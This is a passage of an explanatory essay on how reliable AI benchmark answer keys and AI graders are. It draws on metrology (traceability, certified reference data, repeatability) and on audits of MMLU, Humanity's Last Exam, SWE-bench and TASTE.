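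Non-specialists can spot some of the mistakes. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an MMLU question that asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) that could affect a population's growth. The answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is the next option, a sudden reduction in the animals' food.

In the newest MMLU audit, released on 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. MMLU would therefore fail the genome consortium's check by a wide margin, at least for disagreements between the key and a group of leading models. The 63 errors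 are 1.2% of the questions, which is a minimum because the audit could not detect wrong keys that matched the models' answers.

Harder tests tend to have more errors in their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the literature, and human experts checked a sample of its findings. The exam makers' own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives lower figures for expert disagreement with the key, 15.4% for the public questions and about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health.

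The way the makers chose the questions is probably part of the explanation. They kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a correct answer counts as a failure when the key is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question and 5% of the keys are wrong. If models match the key on 80% of the 950 sound questions and on none of the 50 faulty ones, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The filter alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 21%.

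Two groups have since corrected the exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted only about a quarter of the questions unchanged, revised just under half, and set aside the remaining 689 as uncertain, with notes on the reasons. The exam's original makers cleaned and refined the questions with help from research communities and released HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question exam mentioned above, which is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis notes that its HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with its scores on the older exam, which it runs on 2,158 text-only questions.

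FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, and its publisher, Epoch AI, keeps most of them private. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update addressed errors in 42% of them and left 338 problems, according to the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Keeping the problems private may have protected them from leakage, but it also meant that few outsiders could spot mistakes.

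Coding benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of its tasks, discarded more than two-thirds of them and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported a second audit, covering 138 tasks in the verified set that models often failed. At least 59% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions, typically because the tests required details that the task never mentioned. Those tasks make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, even though developers had already reviewed the whole set.

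The medical audit in *From Small to Large* (November 2026) has the best design of the recent audits, though no doctor took part. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of 612 questions from three groups without knowing how any other model had answered them. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection.

| Group of questions | Questions judged | Keys both reviewers rejected | Share |
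|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The last row suggests that the auditor does not flag questions at random, but it gives less assurance about the rest of the key. Finding no errors in 60 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, so 2,000 such questions could still contain 100 errors. The auditor may also make the same mistakes as the models it agreed with, so clinicians still need to review the flagged questions, as the paper invites them to do.

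Most of these audits checked items where models disagreed with the answer key. This finds errors efficiently, but a certificate needs an error rate for the whole test, and only a random sample can provide one. A sensible audit would check both the disputed items and a random sample, and have experts answer the sampled items before seeing the key.

### How key errors change a score

Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of wrong keys, and w the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong key. Then:

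observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ew

The first term counts the items where the key and the model are both right, and the second counts those where both give the same wrong answer. If e is 5% and w is zero, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 76%. If the model instead picks at random among the three incorrect options of a four-choice question when it is wrong, w is one-third and the score is 76.3%.

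A perfect model can again score no higher than the share of sound keys, here 95%, whatever w is. A model that scores 97.5% must have reproduced at least half of the errors in the key. It most likely learned the key, but it could also have learned from the same outdated textbook as the question writer.

This test for leakage requires a precise estimate of e. With the certificate worked out above, 5% ± 3.3 points, a perfect model could score anywhere from 91.7% to 98.3%, so a score of 97.5% would not be evidence of leakage. An evaluator who wanted to use the ceiling to detect leakage would have to audit the whole key. For SWE-bench Verified, 82 faulty tasks put the ceiling near 84%, though a model could exceed it without leakage because an honest solution will sometimes pass an unreasonable test by luck.

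Errors in the answer key also make progress among the best models look smaller. If one model is right 96% of the time and its successor 98%, the successor makes half as many mistakes. Scored against a key with 5% errors, they get 91.2% and 93.1%, so the apparent number of mistakes falls by only 22%.

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong keys. That assumption probably fails for the medical audit, where the wrong keys were concentrated in hard or unclear questions. The ceiling stays the same, but using the formula to infer a model's true accuracy from its measured score becomes risky.

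### Items on which experts disagree

Some items may have no single right answer to certify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No experiment could settle that, so it uses the preferences of ten safety researchers as the answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers who had not discussed a proposal with each other agreed about it. These researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly better than a coin toss, and 68% of the time afterwards on judgements made with strong confidence.

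The confidence filter raised agreement more than the discussions did. Without the filter, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would match the answer key on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%, and most models did no better than chance. The 77% estimate comes from 85 pairs, so sampling error alone is at least nine points or so either way, and it is larger than that because many pairs share a proposal.

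Each label in the key comes from one researcher, which limits the highest meaningful score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the researcher who wrote the key and the one who checked it are independently right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 77% means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives p = 0.87. A perfect judge of proposals would then score about 87%. A model that scored 95% would probably be good at predicting these particular researchers' choices.

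A better procedure could fix the disagreements among experts that arose because somebody had misread the proposal (17% of disagreements in recordings of the discussions) or did not know the relevant earlier work (9%). The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this allowed a considered opinion. More time might not resolve the disagreements that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) or different views of what makes research valuable (21%).

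Benchmark designers usually drop contested items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes collecting at least three expert opinions per item and excluding an item from the main score if agreement is below 60%. This rule is weak for small panels. If three experts each choose one of two options, at least two of them must agree, which is 67%, so every item passes even if all three answer at random. With five experts, the closest possible split is three to two, which is exactly 60% and also passes. The rule begins to exclude narrow majorities only at seven experts, where a four-to-three split is 57%.

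The alternative is to certify the distribution of answers, as a laboratory can for an uncertain position in a DNA strand. If seven in ten experts prefer proposal A, the key would record 70%. The model would also give a probability for A, and the evaluator would average the squared differences between that probability and each expert's choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. The average penalty is 0.21 for a model that answers 70%, 0.25 for one that always answers 50%, and 0.30 for one that is certain of A. With an ordinary key, the model that answers 70% and the one that is certain would get the same mark.

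This requires many experts. With ten, an observed share of 70% could reflect a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and estimating it to within ten points would take about 80 experts. Estimates for the benchmark as a whole need fewer experts per item, because errors on individual items partly cancel out, but four opinions per item is still few. Also, if three of the ten experts misread the proposal, recording a 30% share would certify their mistake as a legitimate minority view. The discussion stage in TASTE is useful here, even though it did not raise overall agreement, because an evaluator could let experts correct their misreadings before recording the remaining disagreement.

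### When a test set is too clean

Every step so far removes awkward items, and this can make a test worse. Chemists call this problem a lack of commutability. A producer may freeze-dry blood serum or add a preservative so that it keeps for years. Two hospital methods that agree on fresh blood can then disagree on the reference sample, because the processing affects one of them. Even though the sample is stable, uniform and accurately labelled, a hospital that calibrates with it will get its patients' results wrong.

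To check whether a reference sample is commutable between two methods, a laboratory measures it and a set of patient samples by both methods and plots one method's results against the other's. If the reference sample falls outside the scatter of the patient samples, it is not commutable for those methods. ISO 33405 has brief guidance on when this assessment is needed but no technical details, so an evaluator would have to look to clinical chemistry for an example to follow.

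An evaluator could score a dozen AI models on the certified items and on a fresh sample of real requests that experts have carefully graded. Suppose most models score about ten points higher on the certified items, but one scores 25 points higher. The certified items overstate that model's performance relative to the others, so a buyer should not rely on its score on them.

Leaving difficult cases out of a test set can hide many errors. When Wagner and colleagues added difficult regions that the previous genome key had excluded, the new key revealed eight times as many missed variants in one set of results from short DNA fragments. The software had not changed, but the old key had mostly tested it on easy regions.

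TASTE may have the same weakness. Among pairs of proposals that answered the same research question, the confidence filter and the two-point gap removed about 95% of the researchers' preferences. Someone who allocates research money mostly faces close calls like the ones the filters removed. In 74 of the 92 pairs in the final set, the proposals answer different questions. Fable 5, the best model, scored 69% on those pairs and 60% overall, which implies only about 23% on the other 18. Choosing between several answers to one question is probably the more common job, and Fable 5 did much worse than chance at it, at least when it could see the question.

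*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* lists an ambiguous question that asks what a self-referential book by Kramer might be about. The answer key says "coffee table", which makes sense only to someone who knows a particular episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. This is a bad test item, and an auditor should remove it from the scored set. But people often send chatbots questions with missing context. A good response here is to ask which Kramer they mean, and a test without any such questions cannot reward a model for asking.

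The genome consortium handles this by publishing lists of easy and difficult regions along with the key, so that developers can report a separate error rate for each. An AI evaluator could similarly publish a certified core, a harder set with recorded disagreement, and a sample of raw requests. The 689 uncertain questions that Zhai and colleagues set aside would be a reasonable start on the harder set.

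## Tracing an answer back to something no AI model produced

An auditor can show that a recorded answer is wrong only by comparing it with something more reliable. If the auditor is a language model, or a doctor who asked one, the corrected answer key still depends on AI output. An evaluator therefore has to know where each answer came from and whether it can be traced back to something no model produced. Metrologists keep this kind of record for weights, and the record for a grocery scale is easy to trace back to its source.

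### From a shop scale to the kilogram

In the United States, state and local inspectors test grocery scales with metal weights. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* describes how these weights are checked. Wear and moisture change them slightly, so the inspectors' laboratory periodically compares them with its own working standards. It calibrates the working standards against reference weights from NIST, and it sends the reference weights back to NIST from time to time for comparison with the kilogram. The uncertainty grows with each step from the kilogram to the grocery scale.

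According to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the chain continues inside NIST, which derives its working standards from a pool of platinum-iridium and stainless-steel kilograms. NIST sets the pool's value from an internationally agreed figure. That figure comes from experiments that determine mass from the Planck constant, a constant of nature that has defined the kilogram since 2019.

These experiments do not yet agree closely enough for each country to rely on its own. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, which ended in December 2025. Seven balanced a weight against an electromagnetic force, and three added up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The agreed value is the average of the results from this comparison and the two before it. Laboratories had to lower their mass values by 5 micrograms from 1 March 2026, according to BIPM's *Third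 Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*. The top of the chain is therefore an agreed value, though it is based on two very different kinds of measurement.

The agreed kilogram has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, or two parts in 100 million. A traditional field weight is accurate to about one part in 10,000, which is 5,000 times looser but accurate enough for weighing apples. NIST's *Specifications and Tolerances for Field Standard Weights* (2019) requires that a weight's known error plus its uncertainty not exceed a third of the error allowed for the scale. For a scale that may be off by 3 grams, that limit is 1 gram. Laboratories often recalibrate field weights after a year, then lengthen or shorten the interval depending on how much the weights have changed, up to five years.

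Few AI tests would pass the one-third rule. Suppose a hospital can accept an error of 3 percentage points in a model's measured accuracy. The rule would then allow the answer key to contribute at most 1 point. The key in the earlier certificate has an error rate of 5% ± 3.3 points, so it could contribute up to 8.3 points unless somebody corrected it.

### Building a chain for a test answer

Suppose a test item asks for the boiling point of a newly made compound at normal atmospheric pressure, and the answer key gives 412 kelvin. A full trail would lead from the key to a published table, a chemist's notebook, a thermometer, the national institute to which its calibration can be traced, and finally the definition of the kelvin. The links from the thermometer onward are strong, but those between the notebook and the key are weak, because people or programs copied the number and turned it into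 a question.

Possolo and colleagues list what a laboratory must document at each link: the property it measured, the measuring system, the result with its uncertainty, and the reference it used for calibration. The laboratory also needs evidence that the system and the reference were working properly at the time. A typical benchmark file contains a question and an answer, which at best cover the property and the result without its uncertainty.

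Most test items can't be traced to a unit of measurement. If an item asks which drug to try first for an infection, the trail leads from the answer key to a textbook, then to a clinical guideline, and finally to the committee that wrote it. The committee looked at trials, which measured how many patients recovered, but it also weighed side effects, cost and the risk of resistance. The SI doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as the end of the trail.

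### What can stand at the top

Six kinds of anchor are available. They appear here in order of how little the answer depends on anyone's judgement, starting with the least.

A physical measurement gives a value with a stated uncertainty, and another laboratory can repeat it. Measurements can establish quantities and many yes-or-no facts, such as whether a water sample contains lead. Often, an answer can't be traced to a measurement because of how the question is worded. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 95 °C in Denver, so a question about its boiling point that leaves out the pressure has no traceable answer, however accurate the thermometer.

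A computer-checked proof gives more certainty than any measurement, but only about mathematics and about programs with an exact specification. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. A language model can write the whole proof, because the program checks every step regardless of who wrote it. A useful guide for the other anchors, too, is that an evaluator only has to keep AI out of the step that decides whether the answer is right.

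The checker guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but that statement may not match the original question. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the claim that n − 1 is less than n is false when n is zero. A translator can also write conditions that no number satisfies, such as x being both above and below zero. Every conclusion follows from such conditions, so the checker will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. An expert in both the mathematics and the formal language has to judge whether the two statements match.

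Running code guarantees that a particular program gave a particular output on a particular machine. This method covers programming tasks, calculations and puzzles. The output may still be a poor guide to the right answer, as with the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests rejected working solutions. The output can also change with the version of a software library, so the record has to include the whole computing environment.

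An evaluator can test models on a dated event, such as whether a river rises above three metres on 1 May. If the evaluator collects the forecasts beforehand, no answer key exists yet, so none can leak and no model can have written one. The question's definition can still leave the answer unclear, for example when it asks whether two countries will agree a ceasefire and they agree a partial one. The record of the event can also be unreliable, because agencies revise their statistics and the evaluator may learn of the event from an AI-written news page. Such a test is also slow because it needs hundreds of events. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, that alone does not show the model was wrong.

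In a documented expert procedure, two radiologists might read a scan separately and a third settle any disagreement. An evaluator can guarantee at most that another panel would probably reach the same answer, and only after measuring how often experts agree. But such procedures work for diagnosis, legal analysis and many other questions that no instrument or proof can settle. They fail if the experts share a mistake or consult the same chatbot without disclosing it.

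Metrologists detect drift in a standard by comparing it with a second standard over time, and evaluators could do the same with panels. *Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an institute that measures the same object with its primary standard and a separate control standard, then repeats both measurements much later. BIPM similarly uses some of its kilograms all year and others rarely, so that damage from handling shows up as a difference between them. An evaluator could give the same 50 unpublished cases to a main panel and a control panel every year. If the panels' answers diverged, at least one panel would have changed its standards or its tools.

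Some answers are right by convention, meaning that a recognised body has decided them. Examples include the rules of chess, the spelling of chemical names and the Mohs scale of hardness, which consists of ten minerals from talc to diamond. Possolo and colleagues explain that a laboratory links a stone to this scale by finding which of the ten minerals it scratches and which scratch it. Conventions can change suddenly. The correct number of planets in the solar system was nine until August 2006, when astronomers voted for a definition that left eight. An answer key that relies on a convention therefore needs to include a date and the name of the body that decided it.

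Higher-ranked anchors generally cover fewer questions. Most of what people ask chatbots to do, such as giving advice or improving a letter, probably has no anchor above expert procedure. An evaluator could get a stronger anchor by changing the question, for example by checking whether a summary mentions five names instead of whether it is good. The result would be more certain but would measure something else. It is better to use the highest anchor that still fits the original question. A low-ranked anchor can be respectable, since the world's mass measurements are based on an agreed average whose basis, uncertainty and date of change are all public.

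### Answers fixed by construction

Synthetic data weakens an answer key when a model supplies the answers, but it can make an excellent reference when its maker chooses the answer first and builds the question around it. Metrologists have used data built this way to test software for decades, because a calculation can run without an error message and still be wrong.

One of NIST's test datasets consists of 1,001 nine-digit numbers that differ only in the last decimal place. According to a log published by Stata, a maker of statistical software, their mean is exactly 10,000,000.2 and their standard deviation exactly 0.1. A common shortcut finds the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squared numbers. For this dataset, both quantities are about 100 trillion, and at that size the numbers a computer normally uses are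 about 0.016 apart. The true variance, 0.01, is smaller than that gap, so the shortcut can give zero or a negative number.

NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* describes a free collection of 58 datasets with certified answers, some generated and some from real experiments. To certify the answers for averages, analysis of variance and linear regression, NIST carried 500 digits through every calculation. Nonlinear regression has no such exact method, so NIST certified the best available solutions after confirming them with at least two algorithms and software packages. Chemists similarly use two methods to certify the amount of lead in water.

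The generated datasets also help to explain why a program fails. In the set for analysis of variance, a method for comparing the averages of several groups, NIST separately varied how many leading digits the numbers share (1, 7 or 13) and how many numbers each group contains (21, 201 or 2,001). A program that fails as the shared digits increase is losing accuracy when it subtracts nearly equal numbers, while one that fails on the larger groups is accumulating small rounding errors. An AI test could be just as informative if it separately varied the length of a problem and the obscurity of its vocabulary.

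*Generation of Reference Data for Software Validation* (Forbes, Smith and Kok, 2015) explains how a test builder can also work backwards, starting with the answer and constructing data to fit it. Suppose the chosen answer is the line y = 1 + 2x. At x = 0, 1 and 2, the line passes through 1, 3 and 5. Adding 1, −2 and 1 to these values gives the points (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 6). The additions sum to zero, and so do the additions multiplied by x. Those are the conditions for a least-squares fit, so the best line through the new points must still be y = 1 + 2x. The builder therefore knows the answer without relying on any line-fitting program.

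Computers still round the generated numbers, and some problems magnify tiny changes in the data. Forbes and colleagues allow for both by scoring a program with

P = log₁₀(1 + D ÷ (Sε))

D is the program's distance from the reference answer, or the error in the reference answer if that is larger. S measures how sensitive the problem is to small changes in the data, and ε is the computer's relative precision. P is roughly the number of digits the program lost beyond those any good program would lose. In their example, ordinary software lost less than one extra digit on a straight line through five points. On a more complicated curve through twenty points, it lost up to 4.2, while software using 30 digits lost at most 0.2. AI tests have no such allowance for difficult data. The nearest equivalent would be to subtract the errors a careful expert would also make because the question was unclear.

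TraCIM, a European online service, turns this kind of data into a formal test. *Validation of SI-based digital data of measurement using the TraCIM system* (Hutzschenreuter, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A software maker orders a test and downloads the data, while the server keeps the reference answers. The maker runs its software on the data and sends back the results. The server then compares them with the reference answers and returns a pass or a fail. In one test from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, the data are points scattered around imperfect geometric shapes, and the software has to find the shapes that fit best. Factories use the same calculation to check whether a machined part is round. PTB's service carried out more than 90 certifications for users from 21 countries between 2015 and 2021.

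Each TraCIM test must have one correct result, and at least three independent programs must confirm the reference answers. The operator must keep test reports and the matching answers for at least ten years. Tests must also reflect common practical situations "and not academic situations". Many well-known AI benchmarks would break this rule. PTB's *Digital validation services for metrological software and data* mentions work on tests for AI-based software in medicine and manufacturing. These tests will be harder to build, because few questions in medicine have a single answer that three programs can confirm.

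### Puzzles, simulators and tests built by AI

AI evaluators have three main ways to make items with known answers, and the answers are not equally secure.

A puzzle generator starts from a solution, such as a seating plan, and writes clues that lead to it. The answer is as reliable as the program, if a solver has checked that no other seating plan fits the clues. The program can produce millions of puzzles, but they all follow its templates, and a model can get better at those templates without getting better at any other reasoning.

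Simulators cover more of the physical world. EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes, describes MedalCare-XL, a collection of 16,900 simulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Researchers modelled healthy hearts and seven kinds of heart disease, so the correct diagnosis is known for every recording, which is seldom true of recordings from patients. But a simulation has only the features its designers included, while a real patient may have two diseases at once or a loose electrode.

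The mix of cases can mislead even if every recording is realistic. MedalCare-XL has eight equally large groups, only one of them healthy, so seven in eight simulated patients are ill. Suppose a program detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients with the simulated mix, it raises about 788 correct alarms and 13 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where only 5% are ill, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct. The answer key is perfect in both cases, but a doctor who relied on the 98% figure at the clinic would trust the alarms far too much.

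When a language model writes the test items, how far the answers can be trusted depends on who or what works them out. In *MACEval*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o interview 15 models, including itself, on text-only tasks while another model supervised. GPT-4o generated the questions during the conversation, so there was no stored test to leak. It made them harder, for example by using longer strings of text, until the model being tested failed.

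The design did not obviously favour the interviewer, GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 beat the proprietary models on more than 60% of the tasks, whereas on translation tests written by a model, the model that wrote them came first. The difference is probably because a sum has the same answer whoever sets it. However, on one arithmetic task GPT-4o reached only difficulty level 2 as a candidate, while DeepSeek-R1 reached level 10. GPT-4o could therefore mark DeepSeek-R1's answers reliably only if an ordinary program worked out the correct ones.

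Chen and colleagues asked only ten questions at each level. With so few, a model that can solve half the questions at a level could easily score anywhere from 20% to 80%. Generating questions takes very little effort, so an evaluator could ask hundreds.

None of these methods makes a task representative. NIST warns on its *Analysis of Variance* page that a program may pass every dataset in the collection and still fail on a user's own data. It may even pass a hard dataset and fail an easier one. To find out whether scores on generated items hold for real tasks, an evaluator has to compare them with scores on a sample of real tasks, whose answers will need one of the weaker anchors.

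### Records of origin

Evaluators who use answers from the real world need records of where those answers came from. White and colleagues distinguish provenance, the history of a piece of data, from traceability, which also requires a reference and an uncertainty at each link. An answer copied faithfully from an AI-written web page could have a flawless provenance record even though its source is unreliable. The record would still be useful because it would show that the answer came from that page.

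White and colleagues use PROV, a general format from the World Wide Web Consortium that records entities (such as a photograph or a label), activities (such as a radiologist's reading), agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible) and the links between them. The links show, for example, that a label came from a certain reading of a certain photograph. A user could then search a benchmark for every answer in which a language model was an agent. Even in metrology, people further down a measurement chain usually cannot see such details and rely on the accreditation of the laboratories above them.

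The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed image metadata. A camera that supports it can attach a record of the device and time to each photograph and sign the record with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes. Anyone can then check whether someone has altered the file without recording the change. But a signature does not prove that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Many websites remove metadata from uploads, so an evaluator can learn little from a missing signature. Signed capture is most useful when an evaluator commissions new photographs and controls the cameras.

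Watermarks identify text as AI output. A developer can, for instance, adjust a model's word choices slightly to create a statistical pattern that a detector can find but readers do not notice. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI wrote the text, but its absence is weak evidence of a human author, because some models add none and rewording can destroy it. Suppose 240 of 1,000 candidate pages are AI-written, half of those have a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of the watermarks. The evaluator can discard 108 pages, but 132 of the remaining 892 are still AI-written, so the AI-written share falls only from 24% to 15%.

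For labels, the most useful record is a log kept during the work. It would record who the labeller was, the time spent, the software version, the labeller's first answer and any later change, and whether the computer had access to a chatbot. Asking labellers afterwards can't replace this log, because people who seem to have used AI may deny it, as in Xu and Malkin's survey. Even a good log won't show whether a labeller used a chatbot on a phone, so an evaluator who needs to be sure has to pay for a supervised room.

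A reference dataset can have complete paperwork and still contain wrong answers. Kok (2023), in *Case studies for the MATHMET Quality Management System at VSL*, tried out a European quality checklist on reference datasets from the TraCIM project. The checklist had about 40 questions on topics such as responsibilities and the life cycle of the data, but it gave little guidance on how to tell whether the numbers were right. Kok also applied a related checklist to a guide on uncertainty and found no version number in the guide and no mention of an independent review. Several people who wrote the guide belonged to the network behind the checklists. An evaluator who adopted such a checklist for AI tests would have to add a question about how someone checked each answer against the non-AI source it traces back to.

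### Archives from before AI text

An evaluator could avoid much of this record-keeping by using material that predates chatbots. People often compare such material to steel made before nuclear testing. After the first nuclear explosion in July 1945, steel picked up traces of radioactive fallout from the air or oxygen that steelmakers blow through molten iron. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships.

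The comparison holds for independence, because a web archive's copy from 2019 contains very little text from language models, although it does contain machine translations and automated spam. The evaluator has to use the date the archive captured the page, because a site owner can rewrite a page in 2026 and leave "2015" at the top.

The steel problem was easier in other ways. Most countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after a 1963 treaty, the fallout decayed, and new steel is now clean enough for nearly all purposes, while the share of web pages with AI text is still rising. A steel plate from 1940 also shields a detector as well as it ever did, but an archive from 2019 cannot contain the answer to a question about a 2024 law.

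Leakage is a bigger difference. Detectors don't learn from old steel, but developers have trained their models on public web archives for years. A test built from a 2019 archive would have answers that no model wrote but that most models may have been trained on. Old material is both independent and unseen only if it never went online, which is true of many paper files, museum specimens and hospital records. The supply of these is finite, and an evaluator who publishes a test made from them uses up part of it.

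### From biopsy to answer key

Hospital records show how much work it can take to trace a single answer. Suppose an AI is tested on whether a photograph shows a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The photograph dates from 2012 and has never left the hospital. The answer key lists the mole as harmless because a surgeon removed it and a pathologist examined it under a microscope. In 2026 a language model converted the pathologist's report into that one-word label.

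For each link, the table lists what must be true for the label to be right and what the record should contain. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| What has to be true | What the record should contain | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows the mole that the surgeon removed | Position on the body, date, original camera file | 1% |
| The jar contains this patient's tissue | Barcode scans in the operating room and the laboratory | 0.2% |
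| The slides include any cancerous part | Number of slices and where the technician cut them | 1.5% |
| The pathologist read the slides correctly | Name, date, full report, any second opinion | 4% |
| The label matches the report | Model and version, result of a human check | 1% |
| The label is attached to the right photograph | Program that joined the files, result of a spot check | 0.5% |

If the failures are unrelated, the chance that every link holds is 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.985 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that at least one failed. The label is somewhat less likely to be wrong than that, because a swapped jar may contain another harmless mole. The links' failure rates nearly add up to the total, whereas the uncertainties of a lead measurement combine as squares. Small errors in a quantity can partly cancel, but a single failure in this chain can make the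 label wrong even if every other link holds.

Such a "biopsy-proven" label depends on a pathologist's reading of the tissue, although the term suggests a physical measurement. That reading accounts for about half of the doubt about the label. If a second pathologist read the slides without seeing the first diagnosis, and this cut the chance of a misreading to 1.5%, the total doubt would fall from 8% to 5.6%. Perfectly matching labels to photographs would reduce it only to 7.5%. A second reading is possible even in 2026, because hospitals often keep the slides for many years.

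The language model is a minor concern here because it did not determine whether the mole was harmless, and anyone can compare its label with the 2012 report. If the hospital had lost the report and a model had classified the photograph instead, the chain would end in that model's output.

A mole also gets a biopsy label only if a doctor found it suspicious enough to remove. A test built entirely from such labels would leave out the ordinary moles that make up most of what people photograph. For those, the evaluator could use a dated event as the anchor and count a mole as harmless if no melanoma appeared there within five years. This anchor can also fail, because some patients move away and a cancer found at another hospital may never reach the record.

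## AI models as graders and labellers

An AI grader has a larger role than the language model in the mole example, because its verdict determines whether a response counts as correct. Metrologists would treat it as part of the measuring instrument and ask how repeatable its verdicts are, which way it errs, and whether its errors depend on the model under test.

### Why evaluators use AI graders

A program cannot check whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate and clear. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued early for using AI models to grade answers to such open-ended questions, which have no reference answer. Some of its graders pick the better of two responses, while others score one response at a time. Scoring single responses scales better, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but the scores are likely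 to shift more when the evaluator changes the grader.

People can grade open-ended responses, but slowly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 records of AI agents using software tools, which took 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes per record. At that rate, 10,000 responses would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Developers also want grades continuously while they train a model, and human graders often disagree with each other, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out.

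### Verdicts that change on repeat

A laboratory tests repeatability by measuring the same sample again under the same conditions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a grader compares one model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The grader was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. It graded the same responses to 500 prompts in three runs with nothing changed between them. The total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another.

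The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 prompts, 56 in the tested model's favour and 49 against it. Most of these were close calls. Repeating the run changed the verdict on 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can probably accept this. A developer who uses the individual verdicts as training data, or to pick responses for a safety review, would get different labels for a fifth of the prompts. Even the ranking was unstable where models had similar scores. The tested model came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three runs.

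A grader can be more repeatable without being more accurate. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the verdict changed on only 5.6% of prompts when the grading was repeated. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the tested model's score fell by four points.

Rerunning a whole test can produce much larger swings. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use online tools, 23 times with the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The grader accounts for only part of this variation, because the agent took different steps each time and a model wrote new grading criteria for every task in every run. To isolate the grader's effect, someone would have to regrade the same recorded runs against the same criteria.

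The spread is still surprisingly large. If each task had independently had a 69.4% chance of a pass (the average score), the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points. Either most tasks were close to toss-ups, or something affected many tasks in a run at once, such as a faulty tool.

Averaging the 23 runs would cut the standard uncertainty from this variation to about 1.1 points, but it would not remove mistakes the grader makes every time. Experts who checked one set of 95 LiveMCPBench verdicts disagreed with 29 of them.

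### Errors that graders share

Some evaluators use a panel of several AI graders and take the majority verdict. This works well if the graders make different mistakes. If the votes of k graders have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

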